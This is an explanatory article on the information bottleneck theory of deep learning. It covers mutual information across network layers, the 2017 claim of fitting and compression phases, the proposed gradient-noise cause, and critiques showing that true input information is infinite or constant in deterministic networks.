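# The information bottleneck theory of deep learning and the dispute over compression across layers

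## Mutual information and the layers of a network

The information bottleneck theory of deep learning is an attempt to explain how neural networks learn, using Claude Shannon's mathematics of communication. A deep neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into a label, such as "lion", through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. According to the theory, a good network keeps whatever its input reveals about the label and discards the rest. *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) proposed analysing deep networks in this way. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) reported that training has a short fitting phase, in which the layers gain information about the label, and then a long compression phase, in which they lose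 information about the input. Other researchers soon questioned the compression phase, and much of the dispute concerns what "information" can mean inside a network and whether the 2017 measurements captured it.

The networks at issue are feedforward networks, which have no loops. Write T_ℓ for the activity of layer ℓ, meaning the outputs of all its neurons together, and T₀ for the input. Each layer then computes

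T_ℓ = σ(W_ℓ T_{ℓ−1} + v_ℓ),

where W_ℓ is a matrix of weights, v_ℓ is a vector of constants and σ is an activation function that acts on each entry separately. Training changes W and v and leaves σ alone.

Two activation functions recur in the dispute. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A tanh neuron saturates when its summed input is so far from zero that its output is close to −1 or 1 and hardly changes. For example, tanh(3) is about 0.995 and tanh(4) is about 0.999. ReLU has no upper limit, which is why Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) contrast it with "double-sided saturating" functions such as tanh in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*.

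### Entropy and mutual information

Let X be the input, Y its label and T the activity of one whole layer. All three are random variables, because chance decides which input arrives. The network itself need not contain any randomness. The entropy of X,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

measures in bits how uncertain its value is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable with eight equally likely values has 3. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows T:

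H(X|T) = −Σ p(x,t) log₂ p(x|t).

Mutual information is the difference between the two, the average amount by which knowing T reduces uncertainty about X:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) = Σ p(x,t) log₂ [p(x,t) / (p(x) p(t))].

The right-hand form is symmetric in X and T, so I(X;T) also equals H(T) − H(T|X). It is zero exactly when X and T are independent. If the network adds no noise, X determines T, so H(T|X) is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of the layer's activity. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) uses this equality for networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1. The sums above assume variables with finitely many values, and real-valued activity raises additional difficulties.

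I(X;T) is a layer's input information, and I(T;Y) is its label information. A factor of variation, F, is a property that differs between inputs, such as the position or colour of an object in a picture, and I(F;T) is the layer's factor information.

Most of the dispute depends on two properties of mutual information. The first is that invertible maps leave it unchanged, so I(ψ(X);φ(T)) = I(X;T) whenever ψ and φ are invertible. Shuffling a layer's neurons or doubling all their outputs therefore doesn't change the layer's mutual information with the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby welcome this property because it lets them treat networks with different neurons as equivalent, but they concede that it comes "with a high cost". Randomly permuting the input patterns also leaves mutual information unchanged, so mutual information alone cannot distinguish a simple rule from a very complicated one.

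The other property is the data processing inequality. Suppose that Z depends on X only by way of T. Statisticians write this as X → T → Z and call it a Markov chain. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;T).

The proof is short. One can split the information that T and Z jointly carry about X in either order:

I(X;T) + I(X;Z|T) = I(X;Z) + I(X;T|Z).

Given T, Z adds no information about X, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. Further processing of T can preserve or lose information about X, but cannot add any.

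### Why true information cannot rise with depth

Each layer of a feedforward network reads only the layer before it. The labels shape the weights during training, but with the weights held fixed a layer has no access to the label except through the input in front of it. The variables therefore form a chain,

Y → X → T₁ → T₂ → … → T_L,

and the data processing inequality, link by link, gives

H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ … ≥ I(X;T_L),

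I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ … ≥ I(T_L;Y).

Tishby and Zaslavsky observed that when a layer loses information about the label, no later layer can recover it. Information about a factor F cannot increase with depth either, because F affects the layers only through the input. In a noiseless network with finitely many activity patterns, two successive layers carry the same amount of information about the input only if the map between them is one-to-one on the patterns that occur.

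In a residual network, each block adds the result of its computation to its input, so the chain runs from one block's output to the next and does not include the activity inside a block on its own. The inequalities are guaranteed only for the true values of mutual information. Geiger (2020) points out in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* that estimates need not obey them.

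In one example, the input X = (a, b, c) consists of three independent fair bits, and the label is Y = a. Layer 1 keeps (a, b), and layer 2 keeps only a.

| | Activity | Input information | Label information | Information about factor b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (a, b, c) | 3 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Layer 1 | (a, b) | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Layer 2 | a | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The eight inputs are equally likely, so H(X) is 3 bits. Each value of layer 1 is compatible with two inputs, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so layer 1 carries 3 − 1 = 2 bits of information about the input. Each value of layer 2 is compatible with four inputs, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, so layer 2 carries 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Both layers determine a, so information about the label stays at 1 bit. Layer 1 also determines b, but layer 2 gives no information about it.

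These figures do not measure how easily a later stage could read the label or the factor. Researchers often test that with a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained on the activity of a frozen layer. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied probes for the object class to ResNet-50, a residual network for classifying photographs. The probes misclassified 94% of validation images after the first block and 31% after the last, with almost steady improvement in between. Label information cannot increase from one block to the next, so the probes improved because the deeper layers had put that information into a form that a linear classifier could use.

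The three bits can reproduce the effect. If layer 1 holds b and a ⊕ b, which is 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they agree, those two values determine a, so the label information is still 1 bit. However, no linear classifier on them gets more than three of the four cases right. If a later layer holds a itself, a linear probe there gets all four right, even though the layer adds no information about the label.

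### Sufficient statistics and the bottleneck objective

All three representations in the table predict the label perfectly, but layer 2 keeps the least information about the input. Statisticians call such a representation a minimal sufficient statistic. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) traces the idea of a sufficient statistic to Ronald Fisher in 1922 and the minimal kind to later work by Lehmann and Scheffé. A function S(X) is sufficient for Y when it retains all the information the input has about the label, that is, when I(S(X);Y) = I(X;Y). The input itself always meets this condition, so sufficiency alone doesn't require compression. A sufficient statistic is minimal when one can compute it from any other sufficient statistic, which makes it the coarsest grouping of inputs that loses no information about the label. In the example, (a, b, c), (a, b) and a are all sufficient,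 but only a is minimal.

Real data seldom allow anything so neat. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note that, outside a special class of distributions called exponential families, the dimension of a sufficient statistic depends on the size of the sample. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, relaxed the requirement. They allowed T to be a random function of X, and they allowed it to lose some label information if the saving elsewhere was worth it. Their objective is

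min I(X;T) − β I(T;Y),

where the minimum runs over all ways p(t|x) of assigning representations to inputs. The first term counts the bits that T spends on the input, the second counts the bits it holds about the label, and β sets the rate of exchange. At β = 0 the best choice is to map every input to a single point. As β grows towards infinity, the solution moves towards ever finer detail. The "bottleneck" is the limited set of summaries through which information about Y has to pass.

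"The Information Bottleneck Method" uses speech as an example. A transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave but loses no information about the words. Identifying the speaker would require a different summary, because relevance, on this definition, depends entirely on the choice of Y, the variable the summary should preserve information about.

Tishby and colleagues also derived the form that any solution must take:

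p(t|x) = [p(t) / Z(x,β)] · exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]).

Z is a normalising constant, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The formula makes x more likely to be mapped to a value t when x and t give similar probabilities for the label. Two very different inputs can therefore share a representation if they predict the label in the same way. Because p(t) and p(y|t) depend on p(t|x), the formula states a condition that the solution must satisfy but does not give the solution directly, so Tishby and colleagues search for one by iteration.

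With β = 2, the objective is 3 − 2 = 1 for the raw input of the three-bit network, 0 for layer 1 and −1 for layer 2, so the minimal statistic gives the lowest value. However, no value of β singles out a compromise, such as keeping half a bit. T can never hold more information about Y than about X, and when the label is a function of the input, the best representations hold equal amounts about both. For these representations, the objective reduces to (1 − β) I(X;T), where I(X;T) is at most the one bit of label information available. The minimum is reached by keeping nothing when β is below 1 and all of a when β is above 1. At β = 1, all these representations tie.

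Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, show that varying β fails to recover the full range of optimal trade-offs whenever the input fully determines the label, as in many classification tasks. Something close to this happens when the input almost determines the label. They add that, in the deterministic case, the layers of an accurate classifier cannot strictly trade compression against prediction. Layers 1 and 2 in the example hold different amounts of information about the input but predict the label equally well. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby restricted their own analysis to labels with some randomness, where each value of β does correspond to a single optimal trade-off.

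### The information plane and two meanings of compression

The information plane plots each layer as a point, with the layer's information about the input on the horizontal axis and its information about the label on the vertical axis. The optimal trade-offs form a curve, and no representation can lie above it. Tishby and Zaslavsky sketched the path that the successive layers of a trained network might follow. Because of the data processing inequality, this path can never move right or up from one layer to the next. For the three-bit network, the path starts at (3, 1) and moves left through (2, 1) to (1, 1).

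Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used the same axes but plotted each layer as a curve that shows how its two coordinates change from one epoch (one pass through the training data) to the next.

Accounts of the theory often confuse two effects that the plane can show, because both are called compression. Compression across depth is a fall in input information from one layer to the next within a single trained network. The theorem already rules out a rise, so only the size of the fall is new information. *Information plane and compression-gnostic feedback in quantum machine learning* (2024) discusses this fall separately from the changes during learning, and notes that input information can shrink by some factor at every layer.

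Input recoverability is related to mutual information and easily mistaken for it. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) tested how well a linear decoder could rebuild each layer's immediate input from its output in nine image classifiers. In seven of them, counting only layers whose filters span more than one pixel, the decoder recovered close to 100% of the variance at the first layer but only 10% to 40% at the last. In another, EfficientNet-B0, the recovered share rose from 49% to 79% at the final step. This rise does not violate the data processing inequality, because each layer has a different target to rebuild and a restricted decoder does not measure Shannon information.

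Compression over training is a fall in one layer's input information as the weights change. No theorem requires or forbids it, because the weights after 100 epochs and the weights after 1,000 define two separate maps from the input, and neither takes the other's output as its input. Input information can therefore rise, fall, or do both in turn. If layer 2 of the three-bit network held (a, b) early in training and only a at the end, its input information fell from 2 bits to 1. If it instead began by giving the same output for every input, its input information rose from 0 bits to 1. The finished network is the same in both cases, so it compresses across depth by the same amount.

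Nothnagel and Geiger measure compression over training by taking the peak of a layer's estimated input information, subtracting the average estimate over the last 50 epochs, and dividing by the peak. The layer that fell from 2 bits to 1 would score 50% if it stayed at 1 bit throughout those epochs, while the layer that climbed and stayed at its peak would score zero. The compression phase that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in 2017 was this kind of fall during training, which the data processing inequality gave them no reason to expect.

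## The claim that networks first fit and then compress

The compression phase entered the theory with the 2017 experiment. The 2015 proposal behind it had no measurements and did not divide training into phases. In that proposal, Tishby and Zaslavsky argued that each layer of a good network should end up keeping as much information about the label as possible, and as little as possible of everything else in the previous layer. Such layers would lie close to the bottleneck bound, the curve of optimal trade-offs on the information plane, and deeper layers would correspond to smaller values of β.

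Tishby and Zaslavsky made a statistical argument for compression. A network learns from only n examples, so any estimate of how much its representation reveals about the label carries an error. They took a bound on that error from earlier work by Shamir, Sabato and Tishby. The bound is of order K·m/√n, where K is the number of values the representation can take and m is the number of labels. They replaced K with an effective number of values, 2^I(X;T), where I(X;T) is the information that layer T holds about the input X. A layer with 10 bits of input information therefore counts as having about a thousand values, and a layer with 2 bits as having four. The raw input has the most information about the label, but by this measure it is too complex to guarantee good predictions on new data. They concluded that compression is "necessary for generalization". However, the bound only gives conditions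 that guarantee good performance, and a network can perform well without meeting them.

They saw no reason to think that existing training methods would reach the best point on the curve, though they expected trained layers to lie in its direction. They also thought layers would need some randomness to get close to the bound.

### A problem small enough to enumerate

Mutual information is very hard to estimate for inputs like photographs, so Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby built a problem in which they could list every possible input. Each input is 12 binary digits, one for each of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, which gives 4,096 equally likely patterns and an input entropy of 12 bits. The label depends only on properties of a pattern that stay the same when the sphere is rotated. Rotations sort the patterns into 64 groups, called orbits, and all patterns in an orbit have the same label probabilities.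 The orbit is therefore a sufficient statistic, and specifying it takes at most 6 bits.

To generate labels, they computed a number f(x) from each pattern's spherical harmonics, which play the part on a sphere that frequencies play in a sound. They then set

p(y = 1|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(f(x) − θ))).

They chose θ to make the two labels about equally common, and made γ large enough that the input carried about 0.99 bits of information about the label. A network could therefore discard about 11 of the 12 input bits and still predict the label almost as well.

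Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby deliberately made the labels slightly random. Mutual information alone cannot distinguish a simple rule from a complicated one, so they let the label probability change gradually near the boundary between the two classes, which makes p(y|x) reflect the shape of that boundary. The noise whose role they called "crucial" is in the labels. The layers of their networks were deterministic, although for the analysis they treated the neurons' sigmoidal outputs as probabilities.

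The networks were fully connected, with tanh neurons in the hidden layers and a sigmoidal output. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained them by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly estimates the slope of the error from a small random batch of examples and moves the weights slightly downhill. They added no explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

The paper gives different layer widths in different places. The setup description lists hidden layers of 12-10-7-5-4-3-2 neurons and refers to the plot of gradient statistics. The plot of training paths for different amounts of data uses 12-10-8-6-4-2-1, where 12 is the input and 1 is the output. In the plot comparing networks of different depths, the first hidden layer has 12 neurons and each later layer has two fewer. All these networks narrow towards the output, and this narrowing alone limits how much information the last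 layers can hold.

To measure information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal intervals and recorded only which interval each neuron's output fell into. They ran all 4,096 patterns through the network and computed both kinds of information from the resulting table. Two inputs count as different in a layer only if at least one neuron's outputs for them fall in different intervals. A layer of two neurons has 30 × 30 = 900 possible combinations of intervals, so it can register at most 9.8 bits. The label information covers every pattern, including those left out of training, so it reflects performance on new data.

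The network computes with the unrounded outputs, however, and critics later argued that rounding saturated neurons produces much of the measured compression.

### What the information plane showed

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 networks, each with its own random initial weights and random training sample, for up to about 10,000 epochs. At the start, the first layers held most of the information about both the input and the label, because even random weights preserve most of it. The deeper layers held little information about the label.

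When the networks trained on 85% of the patterns, the layers' information about the label rose within a few hundred epochs. Their information about the input then fell slowly over thousands of epochs, while label information mostly kept rising. This compression therefore took up most of the training time. The 50 networks followed such similar paths that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby felt justified in averaging the paths.

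Deeper layers compressed faster than earlier ones. In the networks with four or more hidden layers, the first hidden layer, which had 12 neurons, stayed in the upper right corner of the information plane and lost no measurable information about the input or the label. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby write that all hidden layers compress if training lasts long enough, but the depth comparison doesn't show this for that first layer.

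Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby also trained networks on 5% of the patterns, about 205 examples. The fitting phase looked much the same, but the compression phase also removed a good deal of label information. They compared this to overfitting, in which a network adapts to chance features of its training sample, and attributed it largely to compression. A fall in input information therefore doesn't by itself show that a network has improved, because I(X;T) does not distinguish the loss of label information from the loss of irrelevant detail.

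Another series of networks was trained on between 3% and 85% of the patterns. With more data, the final layers held more information about the label. The early layers hardly changed, but the middle layers of these better networks ended with more information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argue that this happens because larger samples make finer details of the input relevant to the label.

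They separately tested how close the layers came to the bottleneck bound. For each layer of the trained networks, they put the measured label probabilities p(y|t) into the bottleneck formula for p(t|x) given in the previous section, then found the β that brought the formula closest to the layer's actual assignment of inputs to readings. The five layers lay very near the theoretical curve, and β decreased with depth, as the 2015 proposal had suggested. Choosing β separately for each layer makes a good match easier, so the stronger evidence is that the slope of the curve near each layer, which should equal 1/β, agreed with the fitted β. Like the phases, though, this result concerns the binned activity.

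The evidence from other problems was more limited. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby found the same two phases with a committee machine, a standard test problem whose rule lacks the rotational symmetry, and compression came faster there. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, they measured only the gradients. They argued that the change in the gradients implied compression, but this follows only if their explanation of compression is correct.

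### Gradient noise as the proposed cause

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby make four claims: that training has two phases, that noise in the gradients causes the second, that compression explains why deep networks predict well on new data, and that extra layers help by making compression faster. The information-plane measurements support the first claim, at least for small tanh networks and binned activity, but the other three need separate evidence.

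To study the noise, they compared the gradients that different batches give for the same layer. Shwartz-Ziv (2022), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that includes a revised version of the 2017 paper, writes the two quantities as

M = ‖mean(∂E/∂W)‖ and S = ‖standard deviation(∂E/∂W)‖,

where E is the training error, W is the layer's weights, and the mean and standard deviation run over batches. When M is much larger than S, the batches agree on which way to move the weights. This is the drift phase. When S is much larger than M, the batches mostly disagree, and training is in the diffusion phase. In the 2017 experiment the change came at about epoch 350, roughly when the layers' paths turned left on the information plane.

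That coincidence is a measurement. The explanation for it goes as follows:

1. Once the training error has almost stopped falling, each batch pushes the weights in a nearly random direction. The weights wander among settings that keep the error low.
2. The Fokker–Planck equation, which physicists use for diffusing particles, describes how the probability distribution of the weights spreads. It settles into the distribution with the greatest entropy that the limit on the error allows.
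3. Greater entropy in the weights means greater uncertainty about the input given a layer's activity, H(X|T). Since H(X) is fixed, input information falls.

The last step is the weakest. The 2017 paper states it without a derivation and defers a rigorous analysis to other work. The entropy of the weights measures how widely the weights spread over possible networks, whereas H(X|T) measures how uncertain the input is in one network with its weights fixed. The weights could spread over many networks in which every input produces a different activity. H(X|T) would then be zero in each network, however large the entropy of the weights became.

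Shwartz-Ziv also varied the batch size. For each size, he recorded the iteration at which compression began and the iteration at which the ratio M/S changed fastest, and found a linear trend between them. This is better evidence that the two are linked than a single coincidence at epoch 350, but batch size can affect the whole course of training, so the two events could move together without one causing the other.

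The thesis also contains a follow-up paper with Amichai Painsky and Tishby, which treats training as a continuous process:

dW = −∇E(W) dτ + √(2κC(W)) dB.

Here τ is training time, B is a random walk, C(W) is a covariance matrix that shapes the noise, and κ is a constant that sets the strength of the noise. Both terms act throughout training, but the gradient term dominates early and the noise term dominates once the gradients become small. Shwartz-Ziv, Painsky and Tishby also derive a bound on the information that consecutive layers share, and they argue from it that compression occurs during diffusion for any activation function. Critics later tested the role of noise directly by training networks without random batches.

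Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby looked to noise to explain compression because they had added no regularisation and found no sign that connections were vanishing or weights were shrinking. The weights grew considerably during training. Growing weights can also drive tanh neurons into saturation, so the same observation fits the critics' rival explanation.

They also measured the incoming weights of different neurons within a layer and found them almost uncorrelated. Based on the diffusion picture, they took this as a sign that a huge number of different networks perform about equally well, and wrote that interpreting a single weight or neuron in such a network "can be meaningless". They did not test whether individual neurons could be interpreted.

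### From compression to generalisation

In their 2017 paper, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby write that they believe compression is largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning. They did not compare networks that differed only in compression. In their results, networks compressed whether they had plenty of data or little, but only those with plenty of data did well.

The follow-up with Painsky tries to supply the missing link with a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, it states,

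(training loss − expected loss)² ≤ [2^I(X;T) + log(2/δ)] / 2n.

Removing one bit of input information halves the first term in the brackets, as doubling the number of examples would. With n = 3,482 examples (85% of the 4,096 patterns), a layer with all 12 bits contributes 4,096/6,964, or about 0.59, to the bound, while a layer with 6 bits contributes about 0.009. The theorem assumes inputs of very high dimension, so these figures only illustrate the formula and are not a guarantee for the small network.

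Shwartz-Ziv, Painsky and Tishby acknowledge two difficulties. First, a real network learns its representation from the same examples that appear in the bound, which can lead to considerable overfitting. They answer that stochastic gradient descent avoids this because of how its diffusion phase works, so their account of generalisation depends on their account of gradient noise. Second, when label information is low, an enormous number of different random representations have the same input information, and the bound may not count them properly. They reply that training almost never encounters most of these.

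### Why extra layers should help

The argument that depth helps also starts from diffusion. In simple diffusion, the width of a cloud of particles grows like √(Dt), where t is time and D is a constant. Its entropy therefore grows like log(Dt), so the time needed to reach a given entropy grows exponentially with that entropy. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby infer that compressing a layer by an amount ΔI takes a number of epochs of order exp(ΔI/D).

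Suppose now that each layer starts from the already compressed output of the layer before it, and has to remove only a small further amount, ΔI_k. The total compression is the sum of these amounts, but the total time is a sum of exponentials, which is far smaller than the exponential of the sum:

Σ exp(ΔI_k) ≪ exp(Σ ΔI_k).

With D = 1, a single layer that compresses by 10 units needs about e¹⁰, or 22,000, steps. Five layers that compress by 2 units each need about 5e², or 37. Each step takes more computation in a deeper network, but only in proportion to the number of layers. Dividing the compression among layers saves steps as long as the time needed rises faster than in proportion to the compression, even if the rise isn't exactly exponential.

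To test the benefit of depth, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained networks with one to six hidden layers on 80% of the patterns, again with 50 random starts for each. The network with one hidden layer had still not reached a good level of information about the labels after 10,000 epochs. With six hidden layers, the output layer held all the relevant information within 400 epochs.

This is a large difference, but it doesn't show that layered diffusion is the cause. The formula predicts how long compression takes, while the most striking result concerns how quickly the output gains label information. If the change also came at around epoch 350 in the six-layer network, most of that gain came before diffusion had properly started. The paper does report that compression was faster in deeper networks, and that layers near the output compressed first and seemed to "pull" the earlier ones after them,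 but it doesn't measure whether compression time grows exponentially with the amount of information each layer removes.

The thesis reports a speedup that is substantial but much less than exponential. Shwartz-Ziv measured how many iterations networks of different depths needed to reach 98% accuracy and found that the number fell by a factor of about k^(1/0.55) for k layers. Doubling the number of layers would therefore make training about 3.5 times faster.

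### The two phases in later teaching and research

Teaching texts still present the two phases. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), written for a doctoral course at the Free University of Bozen-Bolzano, describes five stages: a random start, fitting, a phase change, compression, and a final balance between accuracy and compression. The notes warn that the measured path can depend on the estimator and report that later work found the pattern is not universal. However, they describe the randomness of gradient descent as the cause of the phase change, presenting the 2017 conjecture as part of the observation.

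*Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) calls the 2017 paper a landmark study and notes the inconsistent findings that followed. Other recent summaries get the history wrong. The 2015 paper does not predict the two phases, and Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured information only in small networks trained on artificial rules. Yet Spiridonov and colleagues credit the 2015 paper with discovering the phases, and *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) describes them as a prediction from 2015 that the 2017 experiment confirmed on MNIST.

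## Why input information is infinite or constant in a deterministic network

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported a fall in a binned estimate of input information. Without the bins, the true value of I(X;T) in a deterministic network is generally infinite if the inputs are treated as continuous, and generally log₂ n if they are treated as the n points of a data set. Neither value changes as the network trains, so neither allows for a compression phase.

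### Continuous inputs

Suppose X is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a neuron outputs T = tanh(X). Since tanh is strictly increasing, T determines X exactly, including all of its binary digits. Each digit adds 1 bit of information and X has infinitely many, so the mutual information between X and T is infinite.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, the updated version of a 2018 conference paper, reach the same result from entropies. For a continuous variable with density p, an integral replaces the sum:

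h(T) = −∫ p(t) log₂ p(t) dt, and I(X;T) = h(T) − h(T|X).

In a deterministic network, the input X fixes the hidden layer's activity T at a single value, so the continuous entropy h(T|X) is −∞. The mutual information I(X;T) = h(T) − h(T|X) is therefore infinite, provided that h(T) is finite. Tishby and Zaslavsky reportedly noted this problem in 2015.

This derivation assumes that the layer's activity has a density, and often it has none. A layer of 20 neurons that receives a 12-dimensional input can only reach a 12-dimensional surface within its 20-dimensional space, so h(T) is itself −∞ and the subtraction is undefined. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, prove a theorem that covers such layers too. It has two conditions:

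- At least part of the input's distribution has a density that is continuous on a closed and bounded region. The rest of the distribution can take any form.
- The activation function either has a continuous slope that is positive everywhere, or is bi-Lipschitz, which means that it stretches and shrinks distances only by factors within fixed limits.

Under these conditions, I(X;T) is infinite in every layer for almost every choice of weight matrices. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of weights, as a line has zero area in a plane. One exception is a matrix of zeros, which gives every input the same activity.

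The proof depends on how fast a layer's entropy grows as its activity is read on a finer grid. With a grid spacing of 1/m, the entropy of a continuous variable with information dimension d grows like d log₂ m. An input with N continuous coordinates has dimension N. Multiplying by almost any weight matrix preserves the dimension, or reduces it to the number of neurons in the layer if that is smaller. The permitted activation functions leave it unchanged. The dimension of a layer's activity is therefore at least the width of the narrowest layer so far, including the input. Given X, the activity is a single point with dimension 0, and this difference in dimension makes the mutual information infinite. In a layer of dimension 2, each halving of the grid spacing adds about 2 bits, so the total grows without limit.

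The theorem applies to tanh, the sigmoid, softplus (a smoothed ReLU) and leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small positive constant. It does not apply to plain ReLU or to step functions, because both can flatten a whole range of inputs to one value. Amjad and Geiger illustrate this with two ReLU neurons whose difference forms a ramp:

f(x) = ReLU(x − a) − ReLU(x − a − b).

The output is 0 for inputs up to a, rises to b at a + b, and stays at b after that. Let X be uniform on two separate intervals, from 0 to 0.25 and from 0.75 to 1, with b = 0.25. At a = 0.4, the whole ramp falls in the gap between the intervals, so the output takes only two values and I(X;T) is 1 bit. At a = 0.1, part of the ramp lies over the first interval, where the output determines x exactly, so the information is infinite. A ReLU network can therefore have finite input information for a sizeable range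 of weights, but only if it flattens practically all continuous variation in the input.

Amjad and Geiger object to the common description of I(X;T) as hard to compute, because the theorem gives its correct value, which is infinity. A finite estimate therefore reflects the estimator and the data set more than the network.

### A finite data set

Digital image pixels take a finite number of values, though Geiger argues that a continuous distribution is a suitable model for them. The inputs in the 2017 experiment were 4,096 equally likely patterns, so no such model is necessary there.

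When X is equally likely to be any of n distinct points, H(X) is log₂ n. A deterministic layer keeps all of it unless two points produce exactly the same activity. In a tanh layer, two inputs x and x′ collide only if

W(x − x′) = 0.

For any one pair of patterns, the set of weight matrices that satisfy this equation has zero volume. The 4,096 patterns form 8,386,560 pairs, and the union of finitely many zero-volume sets also has zero volume. The same argument applies to each layer in turn, so I(X;T) = log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits throughout the network for almost all weights.

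This number measures the size of the sample, not what the network has learned. Ten thousand test images give 13.3 bits in every layer, and twice as many give 14.3. The value rises without limit as the number of images grows, so the finite case approaches the infinite one.

The label information is also constant. If no two inputs produce the same activations in a layer, that layer determines the input, so I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). In the 2017 problem this is about 0.99 bits, and every layer of an untrained network with random weights already has all of it. If the information plane showed the true values, every layer would stay at the point (12, 0.99) throughout training. Neither the fitting phase nor the compression phase would appear, even though the network learns to classify.

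However, a ReLU layer gives two inputs the same output whenever both switch off all its neurons, and in a narrow layer this can happen over a sizeable range of weights. Training also does not choose weights at random, so a result that holds for almost all weights does not by itself guarantee that a trained network avoids the exceptions.

### Measurements at the network's own precision

A computer stores each activity with a limited number of digits, so any real network has bins, though extremely fine ones. Saxe and colleagues point out that single-precision arithmetic corresponds to roughly 2³² bins per neuron, compared with the 30 to 100 used in the disputed estimates. They repeated the measurement on the 2017 task at full machine precision, for a tanh network and a ReLU network. Information in most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training. Only the smallest layers, nearest the output,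 lost any information, and only near the very end of training.

Saxe and colleagues attribute this late loss to saturation so strong that it exceeds the machine's precision. Mathematically, tanh never reaches 1, but in single precision the computer rounds it to exactly 1 once the summed input passes about 9. If both neurons of a two-neuron layer were rounded to 1 or −1 for every input, only four activity patterns would remain, and the layer could hold at most 2 bits.

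This rounding actually loses information, because the next layer receives the rounded numbers. Defenders of the theory can fairly call it compression. But it affects only a few layers at the end of training, whereas the compression reported in 2017 lasted thousands of epochs and affected most of the network, so the larger effect must come from the coarse bins.

The networks in that check were tiny. For larger ones, Geiger surveyed published measurements and found that the convolutional layers of image classifiers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, appear to act as invertible functions on the data set throughout training. Their estimated input information stays close to log₂ n, and their label information stays high. In one convolutional network with tanh neurons, every layer stayed near log₂ n even though each neuron's output was divided into only two intervals for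 the estimate. This is unsurprising because a convolutional layer often has thousands of neurons, and just 14 neurons with two intervals each allow 16,384 patterns, enough to give each of 10,000 images its own.

A network is invertible on a data set if each image in the set produces a different activity pattern. This doesn't guarantee that a new image can be reconstructed from its activity, let alone by a simple decoder. Geiger's finding is therefore compatible with the poor reconstructions that Spiridonov and colleagues got from linear decoders at the last layers.

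### What happens to the bottleneck objective

The bottleneck objective, I(X;T) − β I(T;Y), has the same problems. With continuous inputs and an activation function that the theorem covers, the first term is infinite for almost all weights, while the second is finite. Nearly all networks therefore have the same infinite score, so the objective can't be used to choose among them.

With finitely many inputs, the objective is finite but piecewise constant. It changes only when two inputs start or stop producing the same activity. Between these changes its gradient is zero, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. Amjad and Geiger assume that the joint distribution of inputs and labels is fully known, so more data would not help.

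They also show that the objective does not measure how convenient a representation is. Suppose four equally likely groups of inputs belong alternately to class 0 and class 1. One network maps the groups, in order, to the outputs 0, 0.8, 0.2 and 1, so a single threshold at 0.5 separates the classes. Another maps them to 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, which requires three thresholds. Both outputs carry 2 bits of information about the input and 1 bit about the label, so the objective has the same value for both networks at every β. Amjad and Geiger also construct networks that have equal objective values but differ in how well they withstand noise in the input.

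Networks trained with objectives of this kind can perform very well. Amjad and Geiger credit this to departures from the original objective, such as including the final decision rule, adding noise to the layers, or replacing the information terms with better-behaved bounds. Noise and discrete activity can make the information finite, so that the objective measures a meaningful quantity.

Even when the information is finite, varying β fails to trace the trade-off curve if the label is a function of the input. This is common, since it holds for any training set in which each input occurs only once. Kolchinsky and colleagues attribute the failure to the shape of the curve, which in this case consists of two straight lines. The first gains one bit of label information for each bit of input information until it reaches H(Y), and the second is flat. A range of β values therefore gives the same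 point, the corner where the lines meet. If the label departs from a function of the input by a small amount ε, all the optimal solutions still lie within a distance of order −ε log ε of a single corner. The 2017 labels have about 0.01 bits of uncertainty left once the input is known, so the exact result does not apply to them, but they are close to the case it describes.

Kolchinsky and colleagues propose maximising a different quantity,

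I(T;Y) − λ I(X;T)²,

where λ sets the price of input information. Along the slope both kinds of information equal some amount r, so the quantity is r − λr², which has its peak at r = 1/(2λ). For a label worth 1 bit, λ = 1 therefore selects half a bit.

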